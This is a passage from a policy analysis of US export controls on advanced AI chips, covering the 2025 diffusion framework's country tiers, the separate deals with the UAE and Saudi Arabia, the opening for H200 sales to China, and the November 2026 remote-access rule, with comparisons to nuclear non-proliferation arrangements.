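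Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by contrast, urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the framework. The company called it essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling, and wanted any amendment to make the rule better at limiting China's access to advanced computing.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed one amendment that would serve this purpose. It would cut the number of H100s each company in a middle-group country could buy without a licence from about 1,700 a year to about 300, then double that limit annually for three years. A smuggler seeking 51,000 chips in the first year would then need 170 shell companies instead of 30.

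All these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, Oracle rents them out, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want more chips. Their predictions about what foreign buyers would do deserve some caution, though their interests don't make their arguments wrong.

### Whether the tiers were arbitrary

Standerski's complaint was accurate. BIS published no findings on individual countries, so Poland had no stated reasons it could dispute or specific faults it could correct.

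Military alliances do not explain the list either. Fourteen of the seventeen excluded EU members belong to NATO, while Ireland was in the top tier but does not. American companies have built many data centres in Ireland, which may have helped it meet the requirement for an AI "ecosystem", but BIS did not say so. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the rest of the EU posed little risk of smuggling.

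The United States could reply that some of its evidence is secret, and that publishing weaknesses in a country's controls would help smugglers. It could also want to keep its bargaining power, which is why Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised against specifying exactly which reforms would move a country up a tier. They did want Washington to say openly that countries could move up, because the framework never mentioned this and so made the exclusion of poorer countries look permanent.

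These replies justify withholding some evidence, but not refusing to give a friendly government any reason. A supplier could privately tell each government which test it had failed and what would count as passing, without helping smugglers or promising a particular quantity of chips.

The NPT's 1967 cut-off is clear, but it rewards the countries that tested nuclear weapons first and has little to do with good conduct. A framework that sorted countries by whether they passed published security tests could be fairer in this respect, because countries could move up by improving their conduct.

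### Dividing the single market

The framework's rules on company ownership would have damaged the single market. A Polish company could not have used the top-tier exemption even for a data centre in Germany, and a German company would have had to promise not to pass its chips to a Polish one. European companies planning large data centres would have had a reason to keep both the data centres and their headquarters in the ten EU countries in the top tier.

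*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, predicted that the restrictions would discourage leading companies from building data centres in second-tier countries. It added that unequal access could cause tension within the EU.

Free movement also gave BIS a reason for caution. Customs officers do not check goods that travel from Germany to Hungary, and national authorities, not the Commission, issue most export licences. If the whole EU could buy chips without limit, a smuggler might choose the member state with the weakest enforcement. But the framework relied on company certificates to maintain a border that the EU had abolished for ordinary trade. An EU-wide register of advanced chips would address the risk more directly and let the United States treat all 27 members alike.

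The NPT divides the EU as well. France is a nuclear-weapon state, and the other 26 members are not. Yet all 27 have the same right to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV, and Euratom applies safeguards to civilian material in all of them, including France. Because civilian trade does not depend on the treaty's unequal classes, they do less damage to the common market.

### Consultation and consent

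BIS issued the framework before it asked for comments. The deadline for comments was 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to begin complying. Poland obtained its promise of consultations only after learning it was in the second tier. The November 2026 rule was also issued before comments were collected. It was due to take effect on publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

A supplier has some reason to set limits before consulting other countries. Public talks about future limits would give buyers, including those planning to smuggle chips, months to stock up. Export licensing is also a national power, and no government has a general right to another country's advanced technology. The United States could still have consulted partner governments in confidence, at least about which group they belonged in. The four months before compliance began also left time to correct mistakes.

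Governments negotiated the NPT and each member chose to join, so the states without nuclear weapons accepted their lower status in exchange for benefits. No country agreed to its tier in the framework, and none could decline it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer parallel because it also sets conditions for buyers who have no vote. Anyone who copied it for AI should expect the same complaints that developing countries have made about the group.

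### Caps and the unequal distribution of computing power

Countries outside the top tier had little AI computing power before the framework existed. In the 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that Gomes cites, the United States and China together had 49 public cloud regions with graphics processors for AI. The rest of the world had 52, spread over 28 countries, an average of fewer than two each. The researchers called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Deserts".

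The count assigns chips to the country where they are located, so it is less useful for showing who controls them. An American company's data centre in Brazil, for example, counts as Brazilian. It also counts a small site the same as a very large one. Gomes adds Epoch AI figures based on computing performance, in which the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together around 10 per cent.

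Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries of the Global South lack the specialised hardware, large data centres and energy supply needed to train advanced models. He says training programmes, new laws and national AI strategies cannot make up for that shortage. He also doubts that the falling price of running existing models will solve the problem, because countries that use them through foreign companies still send their data abroad and cannot fully adapt the models to their own languages and institutions.

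These figures support the complaint that countries start from unequal positions, but give less support to the claim that American limits would have been the main obstacle. A country with no suitable data centre and too little electricity could not have used 50,000 H100s anyway. The cap mattered most to middle-group countries with money, electricity and construction plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Even there, approved data-centre operators could have exceeded it.

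If Malaysia's 117 approved projects had shared the framework's national allocation equally, each would have received about 427 H100s. That is few for a large AI data centre, but some of the projects are for ordinary cloud services. Amir told reporters that mostly Western companies run Malaysia's largest data centres, mainly for their own needs. Many of those companies could have applied for approval and their own allocations.

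In the bank CIMB's worst-case estimate, the 2026 rule would lower Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of current construction. In an economy growing at 5 per cent a year, the loss would be less than a twentieth of annual growth. The estimate does not include what hospitals, universities and companies might lose by having less AI, so it probably understates the cost of a permanent limit.

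A supplier could partly answer this objection by basing national allocations on population or expected demand. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would give India a higher limit and let trusted cloud companies put more than 7 per cent of their computing power in one middle-group country. But higher limits would mainly help countries that can already build data centres. The "Compute Deserts" would need money, electricity and trained staff as well as permission to buy chips. Similarly, countries with a right to nuclear energy still need training and equipment, which the IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides.

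### Whether buyers would turn to China

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Polish industry experts gave the same warning in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). This shift would have required China to sell enough chips of adequate quality to countries willing to depend on it.

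In early 2025, Switzerland had few alternatives to American chips. Swissinfo reported that no other country came close to producing the latest generation. The United States also tried to deter buyers from turning to Chinese chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. A bank or university that bought them would have had to consider the risk of American penalties.

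The responses to the 2026 rule suggest that the United States still had this leverage then. Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia promised to comply. But both depend on American trade and investment in many other ways, so their responses are little guide to how a country with weaker ties to the United States would react. They also cover only the first few weeks.

The warning is more convincing over several years. Each government that fears losing American chips becomes a potential customer for a Chinese company, and those sales would help pay for better products. India set a precedent when it found other suppliers of nuclear fuel for its Tarapur plant after the United States stopped deliveries. Higher limits would reduce the incentive to switch, but dependable terms might reduce it more, because Smith's complaint was that countries could no longer count on American supply.

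### Limits on the leading state

The framework did not limit AI computing power inside the United States, and it helped the country preserve its lead by requiring approved American companies to keep at least half of their computing power there. The NPT at least commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. Although those states still have nuclear weapons more than 50 years later, the other members can cite that commitment.

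The European, Polish and Swiss complaints were requests for more chips, not for American restraint. The lack of American restraint is a fairly weak objection to the framework, because middle-group countries did not have to give up any AI development to get their basic allocation either.

Countries outside the top tier would have a much stronger objection to a peaceful-use bargain if it required them to promise not to train models above a certain size. If a government gave up such training while American companies continued, it would be accepting a permanent disadvantage. It would also have to trust that the leading country's models were safe, with no right to inspect them.

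The treaty proposals by O'Keefe and MIRI avoid this problem because their commitments would also bind the United States. These terms are fairer, but they require far more of the United States than the framework did.

### What a redesign could change

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the favoured group. This would have ended several of the loudest complaints. It would also have left a middle group that was poorer and less closely allied with the United States, and its members could have objected that Washington had given way to countries with influence. Publishing the tests for admission would protect the United States from that charge better than enlarging the favoured group.

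A supplier could also sort orders by size instead of the buyer's nationality. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Buyers of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Operators of larger clusters would have had to disclose how they used the chips and allow on-site inspections. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to obtain security assurances from its government and invest in American AI infrastructure.

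Under such a rule, Poland would no longer be treated worse than Germany, because equal orders would face equal conditions. But the investment requirement would favour the richest buyers. If the United States demanded a matching dollar of investment for every dollar spent abroad, as it reportedly did of Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the cost of a large project would roughly double.

A supplier could keep tiers while giving reasons for its decisions, consulting the countries affected, treating the EU as a single group and letting countries move up. The loss of status for countries in lower tiers would be harder to avoid. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the framework would have harmed American diplomacy by "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Any country just below the top tier could make the same complaint, wherever the supplier drew the line. The NPT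 includes a right to peaceful nuclear use and a disarmament duty, and its members consented to join, but India has long cited discrimination as a reason for refusing to do so.

Cooperative countries also come under suspicion. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after Washington put Singapore on its list of higher-risk countries, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised its cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reported his assurance that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. Singapore still needed licences, and the assurance included no criteria for its companies to qualify as trustworthy.

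## Negotiating access country by country since May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the diffusion framework, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement took eighteen months, and in the meantime the United States decided who could have AI chips through separate agreements, individual licences and a rule written for a single country.

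### The gap after the framework

According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, one reason BIS gave for dropping the framework was that it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them "second-tier". Dropping it gave several of those countries more than they had asked for. BIS still required licences for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Poland and Switzerland were not among the 40, so their companies could buy H100s without a licence, a quota or a security promise.

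The framework nevertheless remained in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement itself counted as a "rule". Agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

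Some exporters may have thought the enforcement pause covered more than it did. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence for advanced chips, even if it was located outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023, well before the framework.

### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The first large agreement came within days of the May 2025 announcement, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised stronger protection against the diversion of American technology and committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it planned at home. To gain access, both the UAE and Saudi Arabia reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar spent on the projects at home.

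The headline quantities were much larger than the quantities licensed. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. That November, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, described plans to use up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Neither plan authorized any shipments.

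In the same month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is a much more powerful Nvidia product than the H100. If each one counts as a single B300 processor, with a TPP of about 54,000, the authorisation for one company comes to:

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP ≈ 119,000 H100s

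That is about 2.4 times what the framework would have allowed a whole middle-group country under ordinary licences, but about a third of G42's reported share for one year.

Deliveries lagged further behind. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and that it had new licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. A government should therefore measure what it has gained from a bargain by counting installed chips, because announced chips can take years to arrive and licences can expire unused.

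### The UAE's own rule

In July 2026, the United States turned part of the Emirati arrangement into a regulation, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export controls generally. It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted recipients that it had approved:

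| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No | The approval does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No | BIS must have listed the parent company |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Not until 6 April 2027 | They must become American companies by then or apply again |
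| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | They may ask BIS for approval, which depends partly on their compliance record |

Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that the change would let the Emirati government receive a wide range of sensitive technology without a licence. The National Law Review cautions that press reports often exaggerated the change, because the exceptions apply only to recipients BIS approves by name and the underlying controls stay in place. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42 and Core42 may receive AI chips but may not use the wider exception for military and other sensitive goods.

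The condition on G42 and Core42 has no close nuclear equivalent. A US nuclear agreement leaves the partner country's power company under local control and restricts what it may do. In this case, the United States asked two foreign companies to change their nationality, which would presumably make them easier to regulate and punish. It would also leave the UAE with less control over the companies that were supposed to give it its own AI industry.

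American officials check compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The UAE's nuclear agreement relies on the IAEA, but no international agency takes part here.

The arrangement also does not depend on peaceful use. The government agencies that BIS approved include the UAE's Ministry of Defence and armed forces. BIS justified its decision by citing the country's export controls, but also its military partnership with the United States, its help in a recent American operation and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the American economy. A country with equally good export controls but no such ties could not conclude from these reasons that it would get the same terms.

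### Two offers to groups of countries

The Trump administration also made broader offers through the American AI Exports Program, created by executive order in July 2025. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The companies name the countries they hope to sell to. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the government can support it with loans, guarantees and technical help.

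The buyer's government does not have to promise anything to join, and the exporter must still comply with export controls. The programme therefore helps sell American technology but does not require restraint in exchange for access. If companies choose to propose projects in poorer countries, it could address one complaint from those countries, that permission to buy chips is useless without money and expertise.

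Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is closer to an alliance. Its members signed a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. They pledged to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. In return, members can expect joint projects, investment and regular consultation, but the declaration does not promise chips.

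Membership has been weak protection against American controls. In November 2026, BIS imposed licence requirements on chips for Singapore, kept them for much of the UAE's private sector and excluded Israeli chip designers from a favoured category. The evidence may have justified each decision, but membership did not secure an exemption for any of the three countries, and a government deciding whether to join would want to know what membership adds to its access.

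### A general rule that lasted fifteen days

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft of a new worldwide rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the office announced the draft's withdrawal on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, required inspections for larger orders, and required government assurances and investment at 200,000 in one country.

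Using the same figure of 54,000 TPP for each chip, the thresholds compare with those of the diffusion framework as follows:

| | Draft of 2026 | Framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest route for a buyer | 54 million TPP (about 3,400 H100s) | 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700) |
| Point at which the government becomes involved | 10.8 billion TPP (about 682,000) | 790 million TPP (about 50,000) |

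Compared with the diffusion framework, the draft would have let nearly fourteen times as much computing power into a country before its government had to promise anything. But inspections would have begun much earlier and produced evidence of how owners used their chips, which the framework largely lacked for buyers outside its approved data centres.

### A route for China

The United States had meanwhile opened a way for China to buy advanced chips, although China had made no promise about AI in return. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

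The rule's limit of 21,000 TPP separates two generations of chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and AMD's MI325X comes just under the limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has 36,000 and the B300 has 54,000, so they do not qualify for the more lenient review.

Exporters must also screen their customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount sold to customers in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP. That would be ten times the national allocation that the framework offered to countries such as Brazil. BIS committed only to considering each application, and it can still refuse a licence.

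Defenders of such sales argue that they earn money for American chipmakers and make Chinese companies less likely to buy from domestic rivals such as Huawei. The conditions also preserve some of the American lead, because China still cannot buy the newest chips. But the decision weakened any future bargain much as India's nuclear exemption did, because a government asked to accept inspections in return for chips can point out that China may buy them without giving up anything.

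### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, but it covers the familiar chips.

Formally rescinding the diffusion framework removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exemption for small orders and the status of approved data-centre operator, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept the exemption for chips used in manufacturing and its claim of worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

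BIS put four narrower controls in its place:

| Control | When a licence is needed | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Five named countries | For advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent |
| The UAE | For advanced chips going there | Recipients BIS has approved |
| Foreign data centres | If companies from China and other listed countries get access to more than 12 million TPP | Computing used only for commercial recommendations |
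| Chip manufacturing | For certain advanced chips whose designer BIS has neither approved nor authorised | Designers that have such status |

#### The named countries

The Commerce Secretary can add to the list of five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

The new rule is stricter and vaguer for the hypothetical Brazilian company that wanted to buy chips under the diffusion framework. Under the framework, it could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Now it needs a licence for its first H100, and there is no published national allocation showing how many it might eventually get. An American company building nearby needs no licence, although the exporter must report the sales. The framework also favoured American operators, but it gave local companies a route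 to approval.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict its imports, demand licences for more exports, downgrade its status or blacklist companies involved. This comes close to making governments responsible for diversion on their territory, as a treaty might, but they never agreed to that responsibility, and good enforcement does not entitle them to chips.

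#### Renting computing power from abroad

The data-centre control addresses a gap in earlier rules. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it seemed they could rent time on them in another country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips rose in neighbouring countries as it fell in China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

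A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals the rated power of about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

If training uses 40 per cent of a chip's 16-bit speed, as assumed earlier, this much computing power would take 39 days to complete 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's proposed treaty would permit. It would take about two years to train a model the size of GPT-4, and more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations at which the framework controlled model weights. A company below the limit could therefore still do useful research or run existing models for many customers, but it could not train a leading model.

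The limit also applies to work split among buildings if the data centres are "linked", which includes having digital connections that let them work as one system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and could run ten separate jobs on them, but pooling the chips for one large training run would risk turning the sites into linked data centres.

The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and obtain the results of the data centre's checks on them, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This transfers much of the verification to private companies. It should produce better evidence than the signed certificates the diffusion framework relied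 on for small orders, but the results go to BIS and not to any body that the host country helps to run.

The rule has two gaps. The first is the exemption for systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, which online shops and social media companies need. An inspector who cannot see what a chip is computing would have trouble confirming that a system is used only for those purposes. The second gap is that the rule applies to foreign data centres, and the National Law Review points out that its text does not cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States.

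#### Chips already installed

The control still applies after chips are sold. Suppose an operator in Jakarta lawfully installed 5,000 H100s for Indonesian customers in 2025. It would have to ask BIS for permission before renting 1,000 of them, or about 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese company in 2027. Suppliers must warn their customers of this requirement when they sell chips without a licence, according to the National Law Review. An operator that already provided more than the limit when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future supplies.

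Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for chips intended "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered chips in another country if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

Many companies had reason to think otherwise. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and a court may have to settle them.

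For a country that depends on foreign chips, this is a milder version of India's experience at Tarapur, where a later American law changed the terms of fuel supply. The operator in Jakarta keeps its chips and its Indonesian customers, but it can no longer plan around the rules that applied when it bought the chips. The American case is also reasonable, because if the control ignored later changes of use, an operator could easily evade it by waiting a few months before renting to a barred customer.

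### First reactions

Singapore tried to show that it could be trusted by offering inspections, and Malaysia by promising to comply. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could be the start of a national safeguards system, but Malaysia did not get a licence exemption in exchange.

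Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls were pleased. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step". He also said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the newest generation, but the January rule had allowed exporters to apply to sell H200s to China.

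The administration seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. Foreign governments that negotiate with one department cannot be sure that another will follow the same policy.

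### Separate deals compared with a general rule

Separate deals have a mixed record on speed, although two governments can agree without waiting for the rest of the world. The UAE had an outline agreement within days of the decision to drop the diffusion framework, but G42's authorisation came six months later and its licence-free status after fourteen months. By comparison, BIS had given exporters only four months to prepare for the whole framework. A deal is faster for a country that is first in the queue, but a country that has to wait while officials negotiate with its neighbours may be better off under a general rule.

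The clearest advantage of negotiating with each country is leverage over particular buyers. The diffusion framework offered the UAE a standard allocation and a choice of standard security conditions. The United States instead negotiated and obtained investment at home and a commitment that the two most important Emirati AI companies would become American or lose their automatic access. It could also take account of facts that no general formula would include, such as G42's past business with Chinese companies.

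But this leverage works only on countries that need permission. Once BIS stopped enforcing the framework, most countries could buy chips freely and had no reason to offer anything in return. Since May 2025, the United States has asked a great deal of the UAE and Malaysia but nothing of Poland, so in Verdier's terms it has had the side deals without the general bargain.

Equal treatment has suffered too, although not in every case. Ending the tiers removed the distinction between EU members, one of the framework's worst features, but the new differences between countries are just as hard to explain. Singapore offered inspections, yet its companies still need a licence for every advanced chip, while the UAE's government needs none, even for its armed forces. Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule, although its company Humain had received the same initial authorisation as G42. Saudi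 officials can now cite the UAE's terms in their next negotiation, just as Emirati officials can cite Saudi Arabia's nuclear terms in theirs.

Defenders of negotiating country by country can fairly answer that uniform rules can be absurd, such as giving India and Iceland the same number of chips. They could add that a supplier needs to treat a known smuggling route differently from a close military partner. These differences justify different decisions but, as with the tiers, they don't justify secret criteria.

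Neither approach has been very predictable. A data-centre company in Malaysia learned in January 2025 that it could buy a limited number of chips without a licence. From May 2025 it could buy as many as it liked, provided it had no Chinese parent. Since November 2026 it has needed a licence for each order. The framework's detailed tables gave it no protection, because a new administration could abandon them in a press release. A negotiated deal may last longer if breaking it would hurt both sides. Emirati investment gives American companies and officials a reason to keep the arrangement going, but G42's current approval lasts less than nine months.

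The strongest criticism is that officials may favour a buyer with a larger investment budget over one with excellent security. A pledge to finance a data centre in Texas does not show where the chips in Abu Dhabi are or who uses them. Poor countries can adopt export controls and admit inspectors, but few could match the Gulf's spending.

MGX has become critics' main example. In July 2026, BIS wrote that it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving the firm. MGX had earlier used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren condemned BIS's decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

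The sequence does not prove that the investment influenced BIS. MGX still needs a licence, and BIS can attach security conditions or refuse. The same rule keeps controls on other Emirati companies and bases their approval partly on compliance, so BIS has not simply exchanged safeguards for money. But it promised MGX a favourable review without publishing a security finding to explain why. An independent report on MGX's controls would have let outsiders judge whether the firm had earned the preference and, if it had, helped BIS defend the decision.

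Investment could support safeguards if a deal treated part of it as a deposit against chip diversion. A supplier cannot easily recover chips from a country that breaks its promise, but it could freeze part of that country's investments until inspectors had accounted for the chips. Poorer countries could deposit a small share of the chips' value, so that they would not have to finance an American data centre to qualify.
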